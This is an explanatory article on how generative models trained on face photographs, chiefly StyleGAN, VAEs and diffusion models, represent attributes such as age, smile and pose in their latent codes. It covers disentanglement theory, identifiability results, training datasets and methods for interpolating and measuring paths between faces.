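# How generative models trained on face photographs represent facial features

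## What a face generator is and what would count as an abstraction

A face generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face, usually the face of someone who does not exist. The best-known one is StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It takes 512 random numbers and produces a colour portrait of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The researchers trained it on 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

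The network is trained only to produce convincing pictures, without labels for age, smile, pose or hair. Yet changing the 512 numbers in the right way makes the face age, smile or turn to the side, while much of the rest stays the same. So something in the network's numbers corresponds to these qualities, at least loosely. It is an open question whether the network represents smiling in a general way that applies to any face, or blends stored smiles.

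### Codes, directions and distances

The 512 numbers are the *latent code* of a face ("latent" because the photographs do not show it). A code with only two numbers could be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Similarly, a code with 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the set of all such points is the *latent space*. The code is much smaller than the image, since a colour image of StyleGAN's size holds 3 × 1024 × 1024 values (a little over three million), or about 6,000 for each number in the code.

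A *direction* is a vector that changes the face in a particular way when added to a code. Suppose $z$ is the code of a serious-looking woman and $d$ is a direction for smiling. The generator should then turn $z + \alpha d$ into the same woman with a smile, which broadens as $\alpha$ grows. Smiling is an *attribute*, a nameable quality of the image as judged by people or by a classifier (a network that sorts images into categories). If adding $d$ changes only the smile, the representation is *disentangled* with respect to smiling. If it also gives the woman earrings, smiling and wearing earrings are *entangled*.

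StyleGAN runs one way, from code to picture. Editing a real photograph therefore requires first finding a code that reproduces it, which researchers call *inversion*. A common method starts from some code, compares the resulting face with the photograph and adjusts the code bit by bit until the difference stops shrinking. The match is often poor. When Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) inverted pairs of real portraits with StyleGAN2 in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, the transitions between faces were smooth, but the faces at the two ends no longer resembled the people in the photographs. *FLUID* (2025), which describes a method for disguising identities in photographs, attributes this to the compression of the image into a code. A failed inversion is therefore ambiguous evidence about the generator, which may handle faces in general quite well even if the code is too small to hold the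 details of one particular face.

Inversion also needs a measure of how different two pictures look. Comparing them pixel by pixel works poorly because shifting a portrait slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values, though a viewer hardly notices. A *perceptual distance* compares the pictures after a vision network has processed them. Karras and colleagues took a weighted difference between the internal values that VGG16, an image-recognition network, computed for the two pictures, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity.

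### Three ways of training a generator

StyleGAN belongs to the family of generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Training involves two networks. The generator $G$ turns a random code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives an image, either a real photograph $x$ or a generated one, and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the pair to counterfeiters and police. Each round of training first adjusts $D$ to tell the two kinds of image apart better, then adjusts $G$ to make $D$ err more often:

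$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this game has a single optimum. There the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every time. Photographs affect the generator only through the discriminator, because the step that updates $G$ uses nothing but random codes and $D$'s responses to the results. Note also what the optimum leaves open. It fixes which faces come out and how often, but not which code yields which face. No term in the formula rewards putting the smiling faces on one side of the latent space, and whether anyone should expect to recover attributes from unlabelled images at all is a problem in its own right.

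A variational autoencoder (VAE), the design that Kingma and Welling (2013) proposed in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, has no discriminator. One network, the encoder, turns a photograph into a code, and another, the decoder, turns the code back into a picture. More exactly, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random draw $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ from that little cloud. Training maximises

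$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalizes the cloud for a given photograph, $q(z \mid x)$, more the further it departs from a standard bell-shaped distribution around zero, $p(z)$. Because the clouds have width and all occupy the same region, codes that lie close together tend to decode into similar pictures. The latent code sits between the encoder and decoder, and inverting a photograph takes a single pass through the encoder.

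Diffusion models work by removing noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) presented in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training takes a photograph $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ to a degree that depends on a step number $t$ between 1 and 1,000:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so almost nothing of the photograph is left by the last step. A network takes $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts $\epsilon$, and training minimizes the squared error. To make a new face, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

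The latent code of such a model is harder to locate. The starting noise is one candidate, but it has as many numbers as the picture (196,608 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels), and the original method adds fresh noise at nearly every step, so the starting noise alone does not determine the face. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) removed that randomness in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. Each starting noise then gives one picture, and running the process backwards recovers the noise for a given photograph with very little error. They also reported meaningful transitions between pictures when they interpolated between starting noises. But when Preechakul and colleagues tried this with portraits, the in-between images kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person. The difference may be partly due to their use of real photographs, since they report that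 the recovered noise depends heavily on the photograph's pixel values.

Researchers have had more success with the *bottleneck activations*, or h-space, of the denoising network. In a typical diffusion model this network is a U-Net, which squeezes the image down to a small grid of values and then expands it again. The bottleneck activations are the values at the narrowest point. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), building on a method by Kwon and colleagues, treats these as the latent code and adds a smile to a face by adding a difference vector to them. Kwon and colleagues had injected the change only into the part of each denoising step that estimates the clean picture. The later paper found that this restriction makes the edits stronger but isn't necessary. Unlike a GAN's code, which is drawn at random, the bottleneck activations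 are computed from the noisy picture at each step, so a code in h-space consists of one set of activations per step.

The other solution is to give the diffusion model an encoder. Preechakul and colleagues trained one jointly with the denoising network, again without attribute labels, to summarise each picture in 512 numbers. Changing this summary gave a completely different person, while keeping it fixed and changing the starting noise altered only minor details of hair, skin, eyes and mouth.

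### The photographs

Much of what a generator can represent depends on its training set. According to NVIDIA's *ffhq dataset* page, StyleGAN's training portraits, the Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) dataset, came from Flickr under permissive licences. Automatic filters pruned the set, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then removed the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo. Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, counted 67,646 source photographs from 14,522 Flickr accounts and noted that none of the photographers or subjects had given explicit consent. Harvey lists 34,854 faces, about half the total, as aged between 18 and 36, and only 2,836 as 60 or older. The researchers trained StyleGAN on all 70,000 images, although the NVIDIA page suggests setting aside 10,000 for validation. This makes it harder to test whether the network treats portraits it has seen differently from those it has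 not.

FFHQ has no attribute labels. Those usually come from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, which is available on MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page with 40 yes-or-no labels for each picture. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced the collection, and a professional labelling company supplied the labels. Some labels describe things one can point at, such as eyeglasses, bangs, a hat or an open mouth. Others include "Young", "Attractive", "Male", "Big Nose" and "Blurry". The labels have faults, but researchers commonly use them as a benchmark. Karras and colleagues trained 40 classifiers on a high-quality version of CelebA and used them to label the faces that their FFHQ generators produced, so whether a generated face counted as young depended on what a classifier had learned from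 labelled pictures of celebrities.

Both collections come in aligned form. For FFHQ, software finds 68 landmarks on each face, and a script then turns, scales and crops the photograph to fit them. *Facial Attributes* (2018) notes that the alignment of CelebA was done with landmarks that people marked by hand. Alignment makes learning much easier because the eyes and mouth land on roughly the same pixels in every picture. A network can tie "mouth" to a place and need not represent where in the frame the face is, how big it is, or how far it leans to one side. NVIDIA also gives a recipe for an "unaligned" FFHQ, which brings back some of this variation by keeping each photograph's original tilt and shifting the crop at random. Alignment cannot remove the turning of the head to the left or right, because no rotation of a flat picture undoes it, and this turning is mainly what "pose" means in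 work on these generators. Because the training faces are aligned, a claim that a direction works "on any face" should be read as meaning any upright, centred face.

### Inside StyleGAN

StyleGAN consists of two networks in series. An eight-layer mapping network turns the random input $z$ into a second list of 512 numbers, $w$. The synthesis network then builds the picture from $w$. The possible values of $z$ form the space Z, and those of $w$ form the space W.

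The mapping network adds neither numbers nor information to the code, but Karras and colleagues use an example to explain why it could still help. Their example is a training set with long-haired women and short-haired people of both sexes, but no long-haired men. Codes in Z come from a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and every one of them has to produce a face that could pass for a real photograph. Z therefore cannot have a region for long-haired men, so the lines along which masculinity and hair length vary have to bend to avoid that combination. The mapping network controls how densely codes fall in each part of W, so it can leave a region empty where long-haired men would be and keep the lines straight. Karras and colleagues conjectured that training would favour this arrangement, because realistic pictures should be easier to make from a disentangled code. The design does not guarantee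 that training will do so, but one can check by measurement whether it does.

The synthesis network works on *feature maps*, grids of numbers that each record how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place. It starts from a grid of 4 by 4 and doubles the resolution until it reaches 1024 by 1024, with two layers at each size and 18 in all. Oddly, the starting grid is a constant, the same for every face. Everything that distinguishes one face from another enters from the side, layer by layer. At each layer a learned formula converts $w$ into two settings per feature map, a scale $y_s$ and a shift $y_b$, and the network applies them to the map $x_i$ as follows:

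$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

This operation subtracts the map's average, divides by its spread, and then rescales and shifts the result by amounts the code determines. These amounts are the *styles*, and later work treats all of them together as a third latent space, S. (Later versions of StyleGAN keep only the scale, so a *style channel*, one coordinate of S, is usually described as scaling one feature map in one layer.) Because the division removes any scaling an earlier layer applied, each style controls only one processing step before the next one overrides it.

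The remaining input is noise, a separate image of random speckle that each layer adds to its feature maps in learned amounts. Karras and colleagues generated the same face with 100 different draws of noise and mapped which pixels varied. The placement of individual hairs changed, as did outlines, parts of the background and the reflections in the eyes, but identity and pose did not. Without noise, the portraits looked featureless and painterly. They argue that a style acts on a whole feature map at once and so suits properties of the whole picture, while noise differs from pixel to pixel. If the network used noise to set the pose, different parts of the face would be posed inconsistently, and the discriminator would penalise the result.

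A forum comment titled *A few ways that StyleGAN is interesting for alignment and interpretability work* connects this split with "natural abstraction", the idea that only some of the information about a thing matters far away from it. The comparison is partly apt, because the network learned during training to put pose in one channel and stubble in the other. But the designers built the two channels by hand, so the existence of a split is not evidence of what the network learned.

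Because styles act layer by layer, a generator can take some styles from one face and the rest from another, which is called *style mixing*. Copying the styles of the coarse layers (4 by 4 and 8 by 8) from face B to face A transfers B's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses but keeps A's colours and finer features. Copying the styles of the middle layers (16 by 16 and 32 by 32) transfers smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open. Copying those of the fine layers (64 by 64 and above) transfers mainly the colour scheme and the finest texture.

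Some of this sorting by size follows from the architecture alone, since a 4 by 4 grid cannot place a freckle. The same design gave a similar result on photographs of bedrooms, where the coarse styles set the camera's viewpoint and the middle ones set the furniture. Training also encouraged this sorting. For the published model, Karras and colleagues made 90% of the training images from two codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer. They measured the effect of this mixing with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). Combining two codes worsened the score from 4.42 to 8.22 in a network trained without mixing, but only from 4.40 to 5.11 in the network trained with 90% mixing. Neither grid size nor mixing explains why eyeglasses move from one face to another whole and in the right place.

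W also has a centre, $\bar w$, which is the average of $w$ over many random inputs. The generator turns $\bar w$ into a sort of average face. Every other code is $\bar w$ plus a deviation, and reversing the deviation produces an "anti-face", in which viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring, hair length and often gender flip to their opposites.

Describing a face by its departure from the average is much older than GANs. In 1987 Sirovich and Kirby applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which data vary, to aligned photographs of faces, and in 1991 Turk and Pentland built a face-recognition system on the result. Each component is itself an image, an *eigenface*, and a face is approximately the average face plus weighted components:

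$$\text{face} \approx \bar{x} + w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_K e_K$$

For pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, 100 to 150 components are typically enough to identify most people, though the first three capture mostly the lighting. But the components are added pixel by pixel, so the midpoint between a face that looks left and one that looks right is a double exposure instead of a face that looks ahead. StyleGAN also uses addition, but does it in the latent space, and a nonlinear network then turns the result into a picture.

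### Four tests of an abstraction

An abstraction is a quality of faces that the model represents in a form that applies across many faces, and not only as stored examples. A number that rises and falls with the quality is not enough. Neither is a compact representation: eigenfaces represent faces compactly, but few people would say they include a concept of smiling. Four tests make this definition usable: generality, recombination, control and independence.

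*Generality* requires that the same representation work on many faces, including faces that weren't used to find it. A vector that makes one man smile by morphing him into a particular smiling man would fail if it were added to the code for a child's face.

*Recombination* is a stricter criterion, which requires the quality to survive in combinations that are rare or absent in the training photographs. Style mixing meets a mild version of it by combining one person's pose with another's colouring. But most such pairings are probably common in the training set, and the network was trained to handle mixed codes. Generating long-haired men after training on photographs that include none would be a much harder test.

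*Control* requires that changing the representation changes the image in the expected way. Reading a quality from a network's internal values is easier but proves less. Liu and colleagues trained a network to recognise people by identity, without attribute labels, and grouped photographs by how strongly a given unit inside the network responded to them. From one group to the next, the average face changed smoothly in gender for one unit and in race for another. This is good evidence that the units carry that information, but it leaves open whether the network used them in the way their labels suggest, because sorting photographs does not alter the unit. A generator makes it simple to change a unit's value and see how the image changes.

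*Independence* means that the quality is neither a stored photograph nor a mere correlation in the data. To check for copies, Goodfellow and colleagues printed the closest training image beside their samples, which can reveal a copy of a whole photograph but could easily miss a copied mouth. Correlations are harder to rule out. In the network that Liu and colleagues trained on the CelebA labels, the weights for "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup" fell into the same cluster because the two labels tend to occur together. A generator trained on such pictures can pass the discriminator's test by producing the two together as often as the pictures do, and only trying to change one without the other will show whether it represents one quality or two.

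## What theory says can be learned from unlabelled photographs

Face generators are trained without labels for attributes such as age or smiling, and even perfect GAN training would determine only which faces appear, not which code produces which face. The code represents such attributes anyway, and the usual explanation is compression. The pixels of a portrait do not vary independently. When a head turns, for example, thousands of them change together, so a short code can save a lot of space by recording the turn once. Theory gives a reason to expect a smooth code organised around a few large sources of variation, but it also shows that the photographs alone cannot determine which coordinates are the right ones.

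### Distortion and rate

The compression argument is easiest to state for a VAE, because its training objective puts a price on information. With the sign reversed, the objective is the sum of two costs, which Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, call distortion and rate:

$$\min\; D + R, \qquad D = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z)], \qquad R = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]$$

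Distortion ($D$) measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the photograph. Rate ($R$) is an upper bound on how much information the code carries about the photograph, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In 2017 Higgins and colleagues proposed the β-VAE, which minimises $D + \beta R$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE, while a larger $\beta$ penalises the rate more heavily, so the code carries less information and the reconstructions are blurrier.

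Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest why a low-rate code might separate attributes. If the encoder's clouds of possible codes are narrow and widely spaced, they are easy to tell apart but have a high rate, so a large $\beta$ pushes them to widen and overlap. The decoder will then sometimes confuse photographs whose codes are close together. This adds least to the reconstruction error if those photographs look alike, which favours a smooth code. The code should also first record whatever improves the reconstruction most, and add another factor only when more precision about the first brings little further gain. Because the encoder sets the width of the cloud separately for each number in the code, it can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different numbers.

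Burgess and colleagues tested parts of this on very simple images. When only a blob's position varied, an ordinary VAE spread the two position factors over four numbers, and a β-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two. In another experiment they gradually raised the permitted rate for pictures of small white shapes. Below 5 nats the model encoded only position. By 7.3 nats it also reproduced size, by 15.4 the kind of shape, and by 23.8 the rotation. However, this second model received the true factors as its input, so the experiment shows the order in which a limited code takes up factors but doesn't show that a network can discover them. They call the central idea a hypothesis. If it carries over to portraits, pose and background colour should enter the code well before a faint smile, which changes few pixels.

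Alemi and colleagues point out a gap in the compression argument. The usual training objectives for generators depend only on the distribution of the images, so they do not measure the quality of the code. If the decoder is powerful enough, $D + R$ can be equally low whether the code carries a lot of information or none. Alemi and colleagues showed this with artificial data that had one hidden yes-or-no variable, worth 0.5 nats of information. A VAE reproduced the data perfectly with a code that carried 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it recovered the hidden variable almost exactly.

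### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the code does carry the information. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled images still cannot determine which coordinates are the true ones, unless one assumes something further about the model and the data. Their argument has four steps:

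1. The images come from a generator $G$ applied to two or more hidden factors $z$, which are statistically independent of one another.
2. There are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every new coordinate depends on every old one.
3. A second generator, which first undoes $f$ and then applies $G$, turns $f(z)$ into the same images with the same frequencies.
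4. A learner that sees only images therefore receives the same data in both cases and must return the same representation. If that representation is disentangled with respect to $z$, it is entangled with respect to $f(z)$.

Only the second step needs a construction. The construction converts each factor to its percentile rank, converts the ranks to standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables, rotates the result, and then reverses the two conversions. If the factors are already Gaussian, only the rotation is needed.

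Take two independent Gaussian coordinates, $a$ for age and $s$ for smile, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{a - s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a + s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both new coordinates have variance $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. For these Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so $(u, v)$ has exactly the same distribution as $(a, s)$. Plotted, the codes form a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation. A smiling, older face with $a = 1$ and $s = 1$ has the new code $u = 0$, $v = 1.41$, and a generator that rotates the code back before drawing produces the same portrait. But raising $v$ by 1 raises both age and smile by 0.71, and raising $u$ by 1 makes the person look older and smile less. No collection of unlabelled portraits, however large, could show that $(a, s)$ is the correct pair rather than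 $(u, v)$.

A rotation does little harm to face editing. Smiling is still a direction, though no longer a coordinate, and adding $(-0.71, 0.71)$ to $(u, v)$ raises the smile by 1 and leaves age unchanged. A worse rearrangement turns every point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. The Gaussian cloud again keeps its distribution, but the vector that adds a smile now differs from face to face, so the code would fail the test of generality even though its images are exactly the same as before. When one vector does work on many faces, something besides the distribution of the photographs must therefore explain it.

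The proof covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary generators, and the researchers acknowledge that real photographs may have structure that a suitable model can exploit.

To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the VAE on seven sets of simple images such as toy shapes and cars. The choice of training objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and the objective together with its strength explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run. They found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels. Settings chosen for their high score on one image set and one measure did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials when both the set and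 the measure could change. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, reports that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. None of the seven sets contained faces, so the percentages may not carry over. The problem of choosing a run still applies to faces, because a researcher who trains several models and publishes the one whose coordinates look most like attributes has supplied labels by eye.

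### Why training favours some coordinates

VAEs disentangle more often than one would expect from the theorem. A β-VAE trained on CelebA, for instance, had a single coordinate that turned the head from side to side. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a shortcut in the design. They proved that rotating the code does not change the VAE objective in its general form. In practice, however, engineers simplify the calculation by letting the encoder adjust only the width of its cloud along each coordinate, not the cloud's tilt, and this restriction breaks the symmetry.

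Their worked example is a decoder that turns two numbers, $x$ and $y$, into three outputs: $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. The outputs depend much more on $x$. If the widths are $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, the expected squared error from the blur is

$$50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2$$

If the amount of information in the code is fixed, so is the product $\sigma_x \sigma_y$. Encoding $x$ precisely and $y$ loosely then gives the lowest error, 24.5 (in units that depend on the amount of information). After a 45-degree rotation of the code, both coordinates matter about equally, so encoding one more precisely than the other helps little, and the lowest possible error is 52.4. Training therefore favours the unrotated code, even though both codes can describe the same outputs.

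For a simplified version of the loss, Rolínek and colleagues proved that at every optimum, the pixel changes the decoder makes in response to different coordinates are orthogonal, meaning at right angles when treated as vectors. They also tested a version without the restriction, so that the clouds could tilt. On pictures of simple shapes, its average disentanglement score was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the β-VAE. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though 0.33 is still a low score.

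The mechanism resembles principal component analysis, the method behind eigenfaces. Both separate sources of variation by how much they change the pixels, which is a weakness because the results may not match the features people distinguish in faces. The leading eigenfaces, for example, mostly captured lighting. If ageing and smiling changed the pixels equally strongly, the mechanism would no longer favour separating them.

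It also depends on an encoder, which a GAN does not have. *IB-GAN* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2021) notes that the ordinary GAN objective does not guide how the generator uses its input. The paper adds a random intermediate code and a penalty on its rate, much as in a β-VAE, and reports competitive disentanglement scores on simple shapes. StyleGAN has no such penalty. Its mapping network begins by taking weighted sums of all 512 numbers in $z$, and a change of weights can cancel any rotation of Z. There is therefore no reason to expect any single number in $z$ to control age, and anyone studying attributes in Z has to look for directions.

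### Assumptions that make the coordinates unique

A model is *identifiable* if the distribution of its images determines its code, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the coordinates or changing their scale. Several results from 2025 and 2026 prove identifiability without labels. They are consistent with the impossibility theorem because each adds an assumption that rules out the theorem's counterexamples. Each result therefore applies to photographs of faces only if they satisfy its assumption.

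Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turn the orthogonality that Rolínek and colleagues found into a definition. Factors count as distinct concepts if, at every point, their effects on the image are orthogonal:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i}^{\top} \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

With a further technical condition on how factors interact, they prove that independent factors are identifiable if at most one of them is Gaussian, which excludes the example of age and smile above. They extend the result to statistically dependent factors, such as gender and hair length, as long as every combination of values can occur. This matters for portraits, where most attributes are correlated. It is less clear whether facial attributes meet the orthogonality condition. Smiling and ageing both deepen the creases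 around the eyes, so their effects on the pixels would be exactly orthogonal only by coincidence. Simon and colleagues propose that orthogonality is close to how people distinguish concepts, but their proof cannot establish this.

A different assumption is that the factors' distribution has a kink, like the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution. In *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, Manring and Huang (2026) combine this assumption with generators that are real analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A rotation would move the kinks out of line with the coordinates, and no smooth function can remove a kink in one place and create it in another. The coordinates are therefore unique except for their order, sign and origin. On CelebA, they recovered several interpretable factors, each controlling its own attribute.

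The guarantee is weaker in practice because a flexible smooth network can, over a limited range, come arbitrarily close to the functions that scramble the code. A scrambled solution may therefore fit a finite set of photographs almost as well as the true one. There is also no obvious reason for the distribution of ages or smiles to have a kink. The theorem doesn't apply to StyleGAN anyway, because StyleGAN's input is Gaussian and its networks use a kinked activation function (the leaky ReLU).

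*Beyond ICA* (2026) shows that when two models produce the same data from different codes, their codes are related by a symmetry of the code distribution, such as a rotation of the Gaussian cloud. Assumptions that rule out these symmetries therefore force the models to use the same code. Combining data from several domains can break the symmetries, and *Beyond ICA* shows how to do this without domain labels. Attribute labels can also help, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) studies which parts of the code they can identify and when the result extends to attributes absent from training. *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (Wang, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) derives identifiability conditions for diffusion models and tests the theory on tasks such as colouring images and converting voices. These results add to the known sufficient conditions for identifiability, but none establishes that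 an ordinary face generator meets one.

### Distances between faces

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, give up on identifying coordinates and ask whether the distances between codes are unique instead. They measure the distance between two faces along the path that changes the image least:

$$d(z_1, z_2) = \inf_{\gamma} \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{dt}\, G(\gamma(t)) \right\| dt$$

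where $\gamma$ is a latent path from $z_1$ to $z_2$. The proof rests on a simple idea. If two generators produce the same set of faces, each code in one model has a counterpart in the other that gives the same picture. A path and its counterpart then produce the same sequence of pictures, so they have the same length, however differently the two models arrange their coordinates. Angles and volumes are unique for the same reason. Straight-line distances between codes are not, unless the set of pictures is flat in the geometric sense.

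The theorem requires a smooth generator in which different codes always give different pictures. Diffusion models can meet this condition, but VAEs may not. Syrota and colleagues still tested the idea on VAEs, training 30 of them on CelebA from different random starts, with 64 numbers per code. They then compared the distances each model gave between the same 100 pairs of photographs. Distances measured through the images varied significantly less from model to model than straight-line distances did, although the faces along the two kinds of path looked much the same.

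A claim that two portraits are far apart in a model's latent space can keep its meaning when the model is retrained, even when "coordinate 17 is age" does not. That meaning depends on how one compares images. A pixel-by-pixel measure, for example, may count a new background as a larger change than a new expression. Distances alone also do not identify attributes such as age, smile and pose, because they do not favour any one set of coordinates.

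### Missing combinations

Simon and colleagues' result for dependent factors requires every combination of values to be possible. Karras and colleagues motivate StyleGAN's mapping network with an example that breaks this requirement, a training set without long-haired men. Their argument for the network combines a provable claim with a conjecture about training.

A generator that perfectly matches training photographs containing no long-haired men provably cannot represent both sex and hair length as straight directions in Z. Suppose one coordinate of $z$ determined whether the face is a man's and another determined hair length. The coordinates are independent, so if half the faces were men's and three in ten had long hair, 15% of generated portraits would show long-haired men, while the training photographs contain none. Using directions that are not at right angles could reproduce a correlation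 between the attributes, but it could not remove every long-haired man, because a stretched or tilted Gaussian cloud still has some points in every corner. A real generator matches the data only approximately, and might produce an occasional long-haired man.

W can certainly be straighter, because the mapping network can leave that corner empty. But the GAN objective doesn't require this, and the mapping network could equally well produce a twisted W for the synthesis network to untwist. Karras and colleagues only conjecture that training will favour the straight version.

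Their measurements mostly agree. They fitted a flat boundary in latent space for each of the 40 CelebA attributes, then scored how much uncertainty about the attributes remained once one knew which side of each boundary a code lay on (1 would be perfect). When they added an eight-layer mapping network to a traditional generator, the score in the input space Z worsened from 10.78 to 170.29, while W scored 6.52. So Z became far more tangled once the generator no longer had to work from it directly. In the style-based generator, W scored 6.81 with a one-layer mapping network and 3.79 with eight layers. However, paths through the latent space slowly grew longer late in training while the images kept improving. Karras and colleagues read this lengthening as a sign of growing entanglement. If there is pressure towards a straight W, it competes with the pressure to produce better pictures.

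The empty corner of W also affects the test of recombination. With real portraits, the mapping network may never produce a code in the corner where long-haired men would be. If so, the discriminator never receives a picture made from such a code, and the training objective doesn't directly constrain what the synthesis network would draw there. It might produce a convincing long-haired man, if masculinity and hair length work separately inside the network, or it might produce a smear. This problem doesn't show up in artificial image sets designed for research on disentanglement because, as Karras and colleagues remark, they usually contain every combination of factors equally often.

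## Tracing and measuring paths between faces

A straight line between the codes of two ordinary faces can pass through codes that the generator never received in training, such as those in the corner of W where long-haired men would be. The pictures along the line therefore give some idea of how the network has arranged faces, including those that training did not directly shape. To study such a *latent path*, researchers choose a route and then measure how quickly the picture changes along it.

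### Straight and spherical interpolation

The simplest route is linear interpolation, or *lerp*, which follows the straight line from one code to the other as $t$ runs from 0 to 1:

$$\operatorname{lerp}(z_1, z_2; t) = (1-t)\,z_1 + t\,z_2$$

Interpolating in a straight line between two codes causes a problem when the codes come from a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. The length of a code made of 512 independent standard Gaussian numbers is almost always close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the codes lie near the surface of a sphere. Two random codes are also nearly at right angles, so the midpoint of the line between them has a length of about $22.6/\sqrt{2} = 16$, which is more than nine standard deviations below the typical length.

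Spherical interpolation, or *slerp*, follows the surface of the sphere instead. If $\theta$ is the angle between the codes,

$$\operatorname{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2$$

Karras and colleagues use spherical interpolation (slerp) in StyleGAN's input space Z, where they normalise the codes, and linear interpolation (lerp) in W, where the length of a code isn't fixed.

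The starting noise of a diffusion model is also Gaussian, so lerp has the same drawback. In *Image Interpolation with Score-Based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models*, Saito and Matsubara (2025) compared the two methods in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Lerp gave blurry pictures that had lost much of their detail. Slerp gave smoother transitions but sometimes doubled objects such as houses or trees, so keeping the code at the right length does not guarantee a sensible picture.

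### Through the average face

One path in W runs from a face to the average face and out the other side. If $\bar w$ is the average code, the path is

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

At $\psi = 1$ this gives the original face. Lowering $\psi$ shrinks everything that distinguishes the face from the average, and at $\psi = 0$ all faces become the same average face. Below 0 the deviation reverses, producing the anti-face. If the original face is an older man with glasses looking to the left, the face at $\psi = -1$ could well be a younger woman without glasses looking to the right.

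This is roughly what one would expect if attributes correspond to directions in W. If apparent age depends on how far $w$ lies from $\bar w$ along some direction, reversing the deviation makes an older-than-average face younger than average. Glasses should behave less symmetrically, because most people in the photographs probably don't wear them. The anti-face of someone with glasses should have none, but the anti-face of someone without glasses need not have them. The path is not evidence that the attributes are separate, since it reverses all of them at once.

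Setting $\psi$ between 0 and 1 is called *truncation*. Generators have few examples of rare kinds of faces to learn from, so pulling codes towards the average tends to improve picture quality but reduce variety. Karras and colleagues found that faces along the path to the average never seemed to have visible faults, and that the average face looked similar in all the networks they trained. For their gallery of sample portraits, they set $\psi = 0.7$ in the layers up to 32 by 32, which left the fine detail unaffected. The gallery therefore shows less variety than the model can produce, but they computed their quality scores without truncation.

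### Perceptual path length

To compare generators, Karras and colleagues defined *perceptual path length*. They pick two random codes and a random point $t$ on the path $\gamma$ between them, take a tiny step $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ along it, and measure the perceptual distance $d$ between the two resulting pictures:

$$\text{PPL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(G(\gamma(t)),\, G(\gamma(t+\epsilon))\big)\right]$$

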